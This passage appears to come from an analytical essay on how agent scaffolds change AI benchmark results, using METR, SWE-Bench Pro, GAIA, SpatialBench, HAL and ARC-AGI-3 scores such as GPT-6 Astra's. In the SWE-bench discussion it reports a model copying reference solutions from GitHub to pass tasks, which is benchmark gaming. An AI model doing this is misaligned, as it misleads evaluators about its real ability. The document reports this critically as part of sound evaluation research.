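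METR used bootstrapping to judge whether the differences could be due to chance, drawing many random samples from the results and recalculating the time horizon for each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

These percentages measure how often one scaffold came out ahead, not by how much. Time horizon estimates are uncertain enough that a moderate advantage could go unnoticed, and METR concludes only that the choice of scaffold doesn't make a huge difference for these two models. The test was also hard for the commercial scaffolds because each competed with the METR scaffold that had worked better for its model in preliminary measurements, which was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. In addition, people mostly use Claude Code and Codex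 interactively, but METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help even though no one was there to respond.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a cleaned-up version of a benchmark of real software problems. They tested three models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks and counted one attempt per task for each combination, for a total of 5,778 runs. The scaffolds were mini-swe-agent, which provides a command line, and Pi and OpenCode, which also have special tools for reading, searching and editing files.

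| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 points |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 points |

The scaffold barely affected the scores of the two stronger models. It did affect token use for one of them, Kimi K3, which used about 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in Pi. Inkling, however, failed nearly twice as many tasks in Pi as in OpenCode.

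Scores this close to 100% leave little room for any scaffold to help, so the small differences for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are weak evidence about harder work. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) leaves much more room. Its 100 tasks imitate the work of junior investment bankers, such as building a financial model or a pitch deck, and took bankers five hours on average. A grading program checks each result against about 150 criteria. Lau and colleagues ran two models three times each in the scaffolds OpenHands, OpenCode and Goose. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged between 52.9 and 53.2 out of 100, and GPT-5.2 between 54.5 and 56.7, so the choice of scaffold made at most about two points of difference. The choice affected speed more, and with GPT-5.2, OpenHands took 1.8 times as long as OpenCode and scored slightly lower.

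### Comparisons that found large differences

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant, which may require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace used 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts at each question. The first scaffold was ReAct, the second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a plan and then carry it out in a fresh prompt. Starace pre-registered the experiment, publishing the hypotheses and methods before collecting data.

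In the main result, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the Level 2 questions correctly in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. The 28-point difference depends on how one treats the many runs of Anthropic models that a software fault ended early, mostly in the two planning scaffolds.

| Model | Best minus worst scaffold at Level 2, lost runs counted as wrong | Same, lost runs left out |
|---|---|---|
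| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 points | 6 points |

About 18% of Opus 4.7's Level 2 runs with the planner, actor and rater never finished. Counting them as failures understates the score, because the model would have answered some correctly. Leaving them out is fair only if they were typical, which is doubtful because the fault arose when a model fetched a web page. The real difference for Opus 4.7 is probably between 14 and 28 points, which is still large.

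Workman, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SpatialBench*, found a similar difference in biology. Their 146 problems involve analyzing data on which genes are active in different parts of a tissue. Opus 4.5 solved 38.4% of them in a slightly modified version of a plain coding scaffold, 48.1% in Claude Code, and 61.7% in a scaffold made by LatchBio, the company where the researchers work. The 95% confidence intervals for the plain scaffold (31.3% to 45.4%) and LatchBio's (55.3% to 68.1%) don't overlap, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance. The weaker Sonnet 4.5 solved 45.1% in Claude Code, more than Opus 4.5 solved in the plain scaffold.

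On the original version of SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in SEAL, the benchmark's standard scaffold, and 55.4% in Claude Code. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite these figures from a leaderboard kept by the software vendor Morph. They point out that six leading models differed by only 4.9 points in SEAL, about half the 9.5 points Opus 4.5 gained from the change of scaffold.

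However, the two Opus 4.5 scores don't come from a controlled experiment, and the original benchmark could favour a scaffold with web access because its problems come from public software projects whose solutions are online. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it still solved only 237 of those tasks once they blocked GitHub. A scaffold that lets a model download the answer can raise its score without helping it to program. I can't tell how much of the 9.5-point gain, if any, came from copying.

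The largest differences come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs models in more than one scaffold. Zhang and colleagues report that, on a small set of software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the coding scaffold SWE-agent and 34% in HAL's general-purpose scaffold. With the same switch, GPT-5 dropped from 46% to 12% and o4-mini dropped by nearly 48 points.

The hundredfold cost reduction that Gundlach and colleagues found in the most extreme cases also comes from HAL's data. They estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold per year, so such a change of scaffold would be worth about two years of progress. Changing the scaffold also changed how the models ranked. On GAIA, any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their relative order when both switched from the general-purpose scaffold to one designed for that kind of research,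 compared with 50% if the second ranking had been random.

### How the choice of models changes the variance explained

Researchers often summarise such experiments by saying how much of the variance each factor explains. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. If every model runs in every scaffold, the variance of the scores splits exactly into three parts:

total variance = variance between the models' averages + variance between the scaffolds' averages + interaction.

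The interaction is the part due to a scaffold helping some models more than others. Dividing each part by the total gives its share.

These shares depend heavily on which models are included. In the following invented example, switching to the better scaffold adds ten points to every model's score, so there is no interaction between model and scaffold.

| Model | Plain scaffold | Better scaffold | Average |
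|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| B | 62 | 72 | 67 |
| C (weak) | 20 | 30 | 25 |

If the experiment includes only A and B, the models' averages are 65 and 67, with a variance of 1, and the scaffolds' averages are 61 and 71, with a variance of 25. The scaffold therefore explains 25/26 of the variance, or 96%. Adding model C raises the variance between the models' averages to about 374 but leaves the scaffolds' variance at 25, so the scaffold explains only 6%. One team could report that scaffolds matter far more than models and another could report the reverse, although the better scaffold scored ten points higher on average in both experiments. Adding a very bad scaffold could instead increase the scaffold's share.

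Two real experiments differ in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues picked three models because they were close together on a coding leaderboard, and ran each twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their minimal scaffold did not retry failed tool calls, compress the context or check the model's work. The improved scaffold added retries and better context management, and the full scaffold added checks and a way to return to an earlier state.

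| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

They averaged the variance across scaffolds for each model, then the variance across models for each scaffold. Scaffold variance was 7.8 times model variance. The same calculation on the nine scores from Dan and colleagues gives the opposite result, with model variance about 4.6 times scaffold variance (16.8 against 3.7). But almost all of both variances comes from Inkling. Without it, model variance is about 0.5 and scaffold variance about 0.4.

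Zhang and colleagues restrict their claim to long tasks and models of similar ability, and they don't claim that 7.8 is a universal ratio. Someone choosing among the top three models on a leaderboard may well gain more from a better scaffold than from a different model, but that probably isn't true for someone choosing between a leading model and one from two years earlier.

### What the percentages are percentages of

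Dan and colleagues report that the scaffold explains 0.3% of the variance in their experiment, the model 2.7%, and the task 32%. The scaffold may still matter despite its small share, because these are shares of the variance in whether a single run solved a single task, and most of that variance comes from task difficulty and luck. About 65% of it was run-to-run variation that none of the factors explained.

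Even a valuable scaffold explains little of this kind of variance. Inkling scored 84.1% in Pi and 91.6% in OpenCode. If half of the runs use each scaffold, the overall success rate is about 87.9%, and the variance of a single yes-or-no result is 0.879 × 0.121, or about 0.107. Each scaffold's score is 3.75 points from the average, which contributes 0.0375², or about 0.0014, to that variance. The choice of scaffold therefore explains only 1.3% of the variance, although switching to the better one prevents nearly half of the failures. The 7.8 ratio is based on averages over many tasks, where most of the luck and all of the differences in task difficulty have dropped out.

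In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, such as simulating molecules and identifying unknown substances. Every model ran in every scaffold in every domain, so a difference between scaffolds couldn't come from one having better models or easier tasks. They report that the base model accounts for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%.

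A crossed design separates the effects of model and scaffold, but it can't make up for a narrow choice of scaffolds. The three models, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120b and Claude Sonnet 4.5, differ widely in ability, while both scaffolds, ReAct and a loop with structured tool calls, are plain. The 41.4% attributed to "the base model" belongs more specifically to a measure of reasoning ability that Ríos-García and colleagues estimated from separate test questions for each model in each domain. Their results are good evidence that choosing between two plain loops matters little. They don't support the broader conclusion that scaffold engineering can't fix the agents' poor reasoning, because the experiment included no scaffold designed to fix it.

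In another experiment from the same study, which comes closer to testing that conclusion, the researchers inserted steps from successful earlier runs into the agent's context before it started. In a machine-learning task, one or two such steps were enough to improve on the usual results. In the domains that required forming and testing hypotheses, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution, and a scaffold that supplies that much is no longer bringing out an ability the model has.

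Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variance in accuracy than models did, after controlling for price. They first predicted accuracy from the cost of the run and the benchmark, which together accounted for about 52% of the variance. Then they measured how much adding either the model or the scaffold improved the prediction. Strong models tend to cost more, so price may already have captured part of the difference between models, and the same goes for scaffolds that use many tokens. HAL's data are also missing many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Most of its specialist scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate a good scaffold from an easy benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues call the work a first pass, and they had Claude Opus carry out the analysis under their guidance.

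### What one scaffold has that another lacks

The size of the difference also depends on what the scaffolds supply. In the three comparisons with small effects, every scaffold let the model run commands and work with files. The extra tools in Pi and OpenCode mostly make it easier to do things the command line already allows, so it is not surprising that a capable model solves about as many tasks with or without them.

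The large differences usually involve a weaker baseline. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left retries and checks out of their minimal scaffold. HAL's general-purpose scaffold requires the model to write and run Python code for every action, even to search the internet. That may be a poor fit for repairing software, in which case the 34 points that Sonnet 4.5 lost reflect the mismatch. Scaffolds can also hurt performance by offering too many tools. Zhang and colleagues cite a report from the company Vercel that its agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% when it cut the number of tools from 15 to 2.

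In Starace's experiment, ReAct had different tools from the two planning scaffolds, although the original plan was to give all three the same ones. ReAct had no text editor, and its model had to navigate a web browser step by step, while the others had web search. The 28 points therefore combine the effects of planning and better tools. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them shows the effect of structure alone. When Starace left out the lost runs, both raised Opus 4.7's odds of a correct answer over ReAct by similar factors, about 3.3 and 3.6. This suggests to me that the tools account for a good part of the gain, though the planning that both scaffolds shared could also explain it.

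The scaffold's structure clearly mattered for Haiku 4.5, the smallest model. When it had to write a complete plan first, it answered only 22.6% of the easier questions correctly, 23 points below its score with its best scaffold. Starace also turned off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, which limits these results. A scaffold that makes a model plan may help less if the model already plans before it acts.

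Scaffolds can also contain knowledge. SpatialBench includes problems in quality control, the step in which a biologist discards unreliable measurements. Opus 4.5 solved 21.7% of these problems in the plain scaffold, 30.0% in Claude Code and 55.8% in LatchBio's scaffold. Workman and colleagues observed that most models failed at this step because they applied cutoffs suited to another kind of experiment. A scaffold whose prompt or tools included suitable cutoffs would correct that error. This is only a possible explanation, because the published results don't separate the effects of LatchBio's prompts from those of its tools and control flow, but it fits the pattern of the gains better than a general improvement in persistence would.

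Lau and colleagues have more direct evidence of the same kind. Changing the scaffold made little difference to their agents' scores, but adding bankers' knowledge to the prompt, such as definitions and conventions of the trade, raised scores significantly, as did guidance on layout. These large gains count as a scaffold effect only if the scaffold includes prompts as well as the loop and the tools.

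A scaffold may also score well because it was tuned to the benchmark. LatchBio built both the benchmark and the scaffold that did best on it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that HAL's specialist scaffolds may be overfit to their benchmarks, meaning that they exploit features of those tasks and wouldn't do as well on others. A fair test would use new problems of the same kind, written by people who had never seen the scaffold. If the advantage disappeared, the original gain would have come from tuning to the benchmark.

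### Budgets, faults and chance

Scaffolds use different numbers of tokens, so which one scores higher can depend on the token limit. A scaffold that generates ten proposals before each action may do better than one that generates a single proposal when tokens are unlimited, but worse under a tight cap. METR had given Opus 4.5 eight million tokens per task in both scaffolds, and its score in Claude Code still seemed to be rising near that limit. METR therefore repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed.

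Few of the other comparisons include such a check. Zhang and colleagues stopped every run after 50 steps, which penalises a scaffold that wastes steps on failed tool calls. A higher limit might have narrowed the gap between their minimal and full scaffolds. In HAL's data, most specialist scaffolds improved accuracy, but some only by using many more tokens. More tool calls don't always improve accuracy, however. On GAIA's harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 calls per attempt and the planning scaffolds fewer than nine, but ReAct was usually less accurate.

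Technical faults can also look like differences between scaffolds. Pi and OpenCode gave the agent a different version of a common program than the grader used. This mismatch crashed the grader, and Dan and colleagues counted 13 runs as failures because of it. METR's scoring code at first rejected some correct answers from Claude Code and Codex because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR found this error by reading runs in which those two commercial scaffolds had done unusually badly.

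Chance makes the gap between the best and worst scaffold look larger than it is. Suppose three scaffolds are equally good, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The gap between the highest and lowest scores will still average about 1.7 points. On a test with only 50 tasks, where each scaffold has a 50% chance of solving each task, the standard deviation is about seven points and the average gap is about 12 points.

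Zhang and colleagues report that the rankings also changed, with models trading places in six of nine comparisons between pairs of scaffolds. But in the minimal scaffold, GLM-5.1 led Kimi K2.6 by only half a point, or one solved task in 200 runs. In the improved scaffold, Kimi K2.6 led GPT-5.4 by the same amount. Another set of runs with the same scaffold could easily reorder models separated by such small margins.

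The most quoted figures are the largest from each experiment. Starace's 28 points come from one of ten combinations of model and difficulty level, and GPT-5.5's gap on the easier questions was four points. The 48 points for o4-mini and the factor of 100 in cost are also extremes. A scaffold can matter that much, but swapping one reasonable scaffold for another will probably make a smaller difference.

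### What a score can be said to measure

An agent's score describes a model and a scaffold together, with a certain budget and set of tools. How much it reveals about the model depends on which decisions the scaffold leaves to the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from a benchmark called ComtradeBench. The agent has to download trade records page by page, retry when the service fails, and remove duplicates. In the original scaffold, ordinary code did all of this. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

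When the team left these decisions to the model and compared its output with the correct records, scores ranged from 0.974 out of 1 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models. The team also had to change the scoring, because the original program rewarded well-formatted reports even if the data in them were invented. Changing the scoring alone made no difference, since every model still tied when the scaffold made the decisions. A high score on the original benchmark was therefore good evidence that the whole system worked, but it provided no evidence about the model.

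The scaffolds in SWE-bench Pro V2 leave the diagnosis and the repair to the model, but the gap between two models' scores still depends on which scaffold they use. Inkling scored 12.5 points lower than GLM-5.3 in Pi, but only 4.8 points lower in OpenCode. A leaderboard that ran every model in Pi would make Inkling look much weaker than it is with a scaffold that suits it, although every model would be tested under the same conditions.

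For this reason, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* calls for every published score to come with a description of the scaffold, including its tools, its limits, how it manages the context and how it checks the model's work. To compare models, Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept either the same disclosed scaffold for every model or a grid of at least two models and two scaffolds. Disclosure takes little effort and would let readers spot an unfair comparison, but they still wouldn't know how well a model would have done in an untested scaffold.

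A model's score in one scaffold directly measures the dependable capability of that combination, but it is only a lower bound on the model's elicitable capability, because a better scaffold may exist. On SpatialBench, Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in the plain scaffold and 61.7% in another, so testing it only in the plain scaffold would have understated what it could do. Even if part of that gain came from biological knowledge in the scaffold, the model still had to be able to use it.

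Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold to see whether the headline score depends heavily on the scaffold. A large change shows that the first score was a poor guide to what the model can do. Similar scores are more reassuring, but only if the scaffolds differ in ways that matter for the task. Two scaffolds that both lack a necessary tool will give similar scores that both underestimate the model.

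## One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two headline scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another. The scaffolds differ mainly in what the model can remember from one move to the next, so comparing the scores is a fairly clean test of whether a scaffold adds an ability or lets a model use one it already has.

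### The games and the scoring

Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. They have to work out what the objects are, what the keys do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that ten members of the public tried each game, and that ARC Prize kept only games that at least two people finished on their first attempt. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. Another 55 are semi-private, meaning ARC Prize tests models on them but doesn't publish them, and the last 55 are reserved for a competition. Both private sets are significantly harder than the public one.

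The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline close to the median for people who completed the level. If the baseline is h actions and the agent takes a, *Schema* (2026) gives the level's score as

min(1.15, (h/a)²).

The formula in the benchmark's paper squares the 1.15 as well, but the paper's text also gives 115% as the maximum. Unfinished levels score zero. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

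Suppose an agent finishes three of a game's six levels, the first in as many actions as the human baseline, the second in twice as many and the third in four times as many. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 6.25%, and its game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625)/21, or about 8%. The agent has completed half the levels, so a low score doesn't mean that it solved almost no levels.

Two features of the scoring favour a good scaffold. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model loses no points for reasoning, running code or simulating the game, however long they take. The scoring also squares action efficiency, so an agent that needs twice as many actions because it keeps relearning the controls loses three quarters of the credit for a level.

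### ARC Prize's original policy

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, ARC Prize planned to use no scaffold for its official scores, but software still had to show the model the grid, pass on its moves and store its replies. Every model received no tools and the same short prompt, which included the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

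*ARC-AGI-3* gives a good reason for this policy. A scaffold can contain its designers' knowledge of the games, and the benchmark is meant to measure how a system handles a game nobody prepared it for. To show this, ARC Prize released a scaffold that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, so the model contributes nothing. ARC Prize lists scaffolds built for these games on a separate community leaderboard, where developers report their own scores and ARC Prize doesn't check them by default.

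The paper also describes an experiment in which researchers built scaffolds around three public games, and ARC Prize then tried them on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. One scaffold, from Duke University, let the model write Python code to search and reorganise the record of its earlier moves. With it, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0.0% both with and without the scaffold.

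Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked on, so the results only half support ARC Prize's conclusion that scaffolds engineered for particular games don't carry over to unfamiliar ones. The scaffold did carry over to TR87, where Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with it and zero without it. The 97.1% also shows that the model could read the grid and reason about it well enough to win. BP35 needed something that neither the model nor this scaffold supplied. Only two games were reported, and they were chosen because they were extreme, so we can't tell how common each outcome is.

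### What the official scaffold discarded

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. It attributes their failures to three weaknesses in the models themselves. The models noticed what an action did but didn't turn it into a general rule, they mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, and they finished a level without learning how the game worked. At the time, no one outside ARC Prize had closely examined the role of memory.

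OpenAI found another possible cause when it looked into the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each reply. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), the official scaffold deleted this reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. If it worked out on move 30 that one key rotates a shape and that the shape has to match a pattern in the corner, it had to work this out again on move 31 unless it had put it in its notes.

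The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most about 42 grids. *Memento 3* (2026) gives a human baseline of 17,135 actions for the 183 levels of the public games, or about 94 per level. Even if a model matched the human pace on a level of average length, the scaffold would have dropped its first moves before it finished.

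OpenAI changed two settings to retain the reasoning from earlier turns and to summarise old messages (compaction) instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The context window stayed about the same size, so a larger window can't explain the gain. Retaining the reasoning saved tokens because the model no longer had to interpret the game from scratch on every turn.

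OpenAI was testing its own model, and it doesn't give separate scores for the two settings. Still, the explanation fits some of what ARC Prize had seen in the replays. GPT-5.5 would name the right idea and then go back to guessing at other games, as one would expect if it couldn't see its earlier reasoning. The explanation doesn't fit a mistake by Opus 4.7, which better memory might only have preserved. In one game, the model misunderstood what a click did, won the first level anyway, and carried the same wrong theory into the second.

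### GPT-6 Astra in both scaffolds

ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games in two scaffolds. In the Standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests in a form that outsiders can't read. It also compacts long conversations. The table gives the score and total cost at each reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

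| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

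The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best from each scaffold, but they come from different effort settings. At high effort, the model scored 54.8% in the Standard scaffold and 99.9% with the adapter, and the run with the adapter cost less than half as much. The gap was 45 points at high effort and 36 at max effort.

Reasoning effort changed Astra's score by 45 points in the Standard scaffold but only about three with the adapter, partly because the adapter scores are already close to the maximum. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than in the Standard scaffold at max, so extra reasoning on each move didn't make up for losing that reasoning afterwards.

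In the Standard scaffold, Astra also scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. Without a private reasoning stage, the model may do its working in the visible reply, which the scaffold can carry forward. At low effort, more of that working would be private and would be lost.

The savings held even where the model won in both scaffolds, which it did in 167 of the 330 combinations of six effort settings and 55 games. On those 167, TNW reports, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. In the max-effort run with the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of completed levels, and about half as many on average, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

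### Whether the adapter added memory or preserved the model's work

Those who think scaffolds add capability can argue that the adapter gave Astra a memory, which the network lacks. The two runs at high effort used identical weights, and the system with the adapter did much better for less money. If capability means what a system can do dependably, the scaffold added it.

On the opposite reading, the Standard scaffold had been discarding the model's own work. ARC Prize describes the adapter as containing no rules of the games, no planner and no program that checks proposed moves. Everything it stores about a game is either an observation from that game or something the model wrote. By contrast, the instructions or tools in a scaffold like LatchBio's may have contained biological knowledge.

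The 45-point difference between the scores at high effort can't decide between these readings, because whether it counts as a gain from the adapter or a loss from the Standard scaffold depends on which setup is the baseline. It is a gain if the baseline is the Standard scaffold, but a loss if the baseline is how OpenAI trains its models and runs them in ChatGPT and Codex, with their earlier reasoning in view.

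Elicitable capability doesn't depend on the starting point, so the second reading is better by that measure. If documented settings in OpenAI's own service raise a model's score to 99.9%, the ability was within easy reach without a clever new scaffold, and a test score of 54.8% left an elicitation gap of at least 45 points.

The Standard score still partly measures the weights, because the model can keep notes and its score depends on whether it writes down what it will need later. Part of Astra's shortfall was therefore due to poor note-taking, a weakness of the model that could matter in any job too long for its reasoning to be kept in full. The Standard scaffold also treats every developer's model alike, whereas a score obtained with a provider's adapter partly reflects how well that company's service stores and summarises reasoning.

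ARC Prize has moved away from a single official set-up. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from either scaffold, and TNW reports that the foundation will publish both side by side.

### Perfect scores on the public games

NVIDIA put Claude Opus 5 in a scaffold called AVO (Agentic Variation Operators), and the agent scored 100% on the public games, completing all 183 levels in 6,624 actions. NVIDIA had built AVO to make programs run faster on its graphics chips. For the games, it changed the tools and gave the model each grid as text. AVO has a persistent memory that carries results and reasoning beyond a single context window, and a supervisor that can redirect the agent when it gets stuck.

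The summary at the top of NVIDIA's announcement describes AVO as raising Opus 5 from a 30% baseline to 100%. The baseline is ARC Prize's official score, which Strands Agents, the maker of another scaffold, gives as 30.16%. AVO's score comes from the public games, which are easier than the semi-private ones used for the baseline, and was obtained with a different reasoning effort. Further down, NVIDIA warns that the two numbers don't measure AVO's contribution.

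The choice of games can change a model's score substantially. In the official scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. If Opus 5's score rose in the same proportion, it would be about 51% on the public games in that scaffold, and AVO's gain would be 49 points instead of 70. These figures for Opus 5 are only an illustration, since the difference between the two sets of games may not be proportionally the same for another model.

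Opus 5 did equally well with other scaffolds. *VISTA* (2026) describes a scaffold that lets the model interact directly with the game, and NVIDIA reports that Opus 5 completed all 183 levels with it in 7,542 actions. In *Memento 3*, the agent wrote a program that modelled each game and scored 100% in 7,518 actions. These quite different designs produced similar scores, which suggests that no single design was essential for this model. One scaffold could still be better than another in ways that a maximum score doesn't show.

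For GPT-5.6 Sol, there are several scores on the same public games.

| Scaffold | What it gave the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Its replies and a limited history | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's settings | Its earlier reasoning, and summaries of old messages | 38.3% |
| NOOA | A Python session to simulate the game, stored memories and a short guide | 85.1% |
| Schema | A method for writing the game's rules as a program, testing it and planning with it | 95.35% |

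The score for NOOA, another NVIDIA scaffold, comes from *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026). Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the score in the last row in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They reran every game that scored below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which raises the average somewhat even if the scaffold is no better.

Keeping Sol's own reasoning accounts for 25 points. The further 47-point gain from OpenAI's settings to NOOA can't come from retained reasoning alone. In a Python session, the model can write a simulation of the game and test moves there before making them for real. The program also calculates the outcomes more reliably than the model could without it. The case that the scaffold added something is therefore stronger here than for Astra's adapter, although the model still had to discover the rules and write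 the program. Some of the 47 points may also come from tuning, because developers can study the public games before building a scaffold for them.

A controlled comparison suggests that particular techniques deserve less credit. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested four versions of a coding agent on the public games, with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at two effort settings each. Requiring the agent to write its theory of the game as a program changed the score by −7.7 to +4.1 points compared with a version that used text. The version with an added verification step always scored highest, but in one case by less than a point. Only using the newer model and raising the reasoning effort helped every version.

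### The rise that the scaffold can't explain

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in July, and Astra scored 62.7% in September. Both models ran at max effort in ARC Prize's standard scaffold, so the 55-point rise has to come from the models. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which combines the effects of a new model and a new scaffold. TNW made this comparison in its launch coverage and later corrected it.

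The model also accounts for most of the difference in scores when both models keep their earlier reasoning. Sol scored 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, and Astra scored 98.6% at the same effort setting with an adapter that provides both. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI ran one test and ARC Prize ran the other, and Sol played the public games while Astra played the semi-private ones. But the semi-private games are harder, so the 60-point difference probably understates how much better Astra is.

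*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) reports a smaller example, from a scaffold that had the agent write each game as a program. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 in that scaffold raised the score on the public games from 41.3% to 58.1%. In the official scaffold, GPT-5.5 scored under 0.5% on the semi-private games. The official scores alone didn't show how much these models could do with better support or how much they differed.

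Attributing Astra's rise to its weights doesn't show that the model is better at every unfamiliar task. A developer can train a model on many similar games, and *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this probably happened, by accident or design, with the two earlier versions of the benchmark. Nothing published with the scores shows whether it happened with Astra. ARC Prize says even a near-perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence because, as Buntz reports, the games are bounded and deterministic, while much real work is open-ended.

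## Whether scaffold gains shrink as models are trained to act as agents

GPT-6 Astra's weights account for most of its rise on ARC-AGI-3, yet it still did much better in a scaffold that kept its earlier reasoning. If training teaches models to do unprompted what scaffolds once made them do, a plain loop will eventually bring out nearly all of their capability. But part of the gap between a plain loop and a scaffold will remain, however good the models become, if scaffolds supply things that training can't put into the weights.

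### From prompts to weights

Several things that current models do unprompted once required added prompts or code. In 2022, getting a model to reason step by step took a prompt with worked examples. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how other researchers then fine-tuned a model on reasoning it had generated itself, which improved its scores on mathematics and reasoning problems. Fine-tuning is further training after the main training run, usually on far less data.

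Tool use also moved from prompting into training. ReAct used worked examples in the prompt to show PaLM how to write a search request. Toolformer instead fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to call a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the computation used in the original training.

A scaffold called Reflexion prompted GPT-4 to correct itself. It showed the model its last action and the outcome, prompted it to say how it could have done better, and added the reply to the prompt for the next attempt. AutoGPT, a popular scaffold of 2023, had GPT-4 write a list of subtasks, put them in order and store the list. Guo and colleagues report that developers increasingly train these behaviors into the weights. A model may therefore plan or correct itself even when the scaffold doesn't prompt it to.

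### How training inside a scaffold works

The developer needs tasks that a program can grade. For *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used questions such as what nationality the director of a certain film is. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in a ReAct loop with one search tool and a limit of five rounds. The model had to look up the film to get the director's name before it could search for the director. A run earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise.

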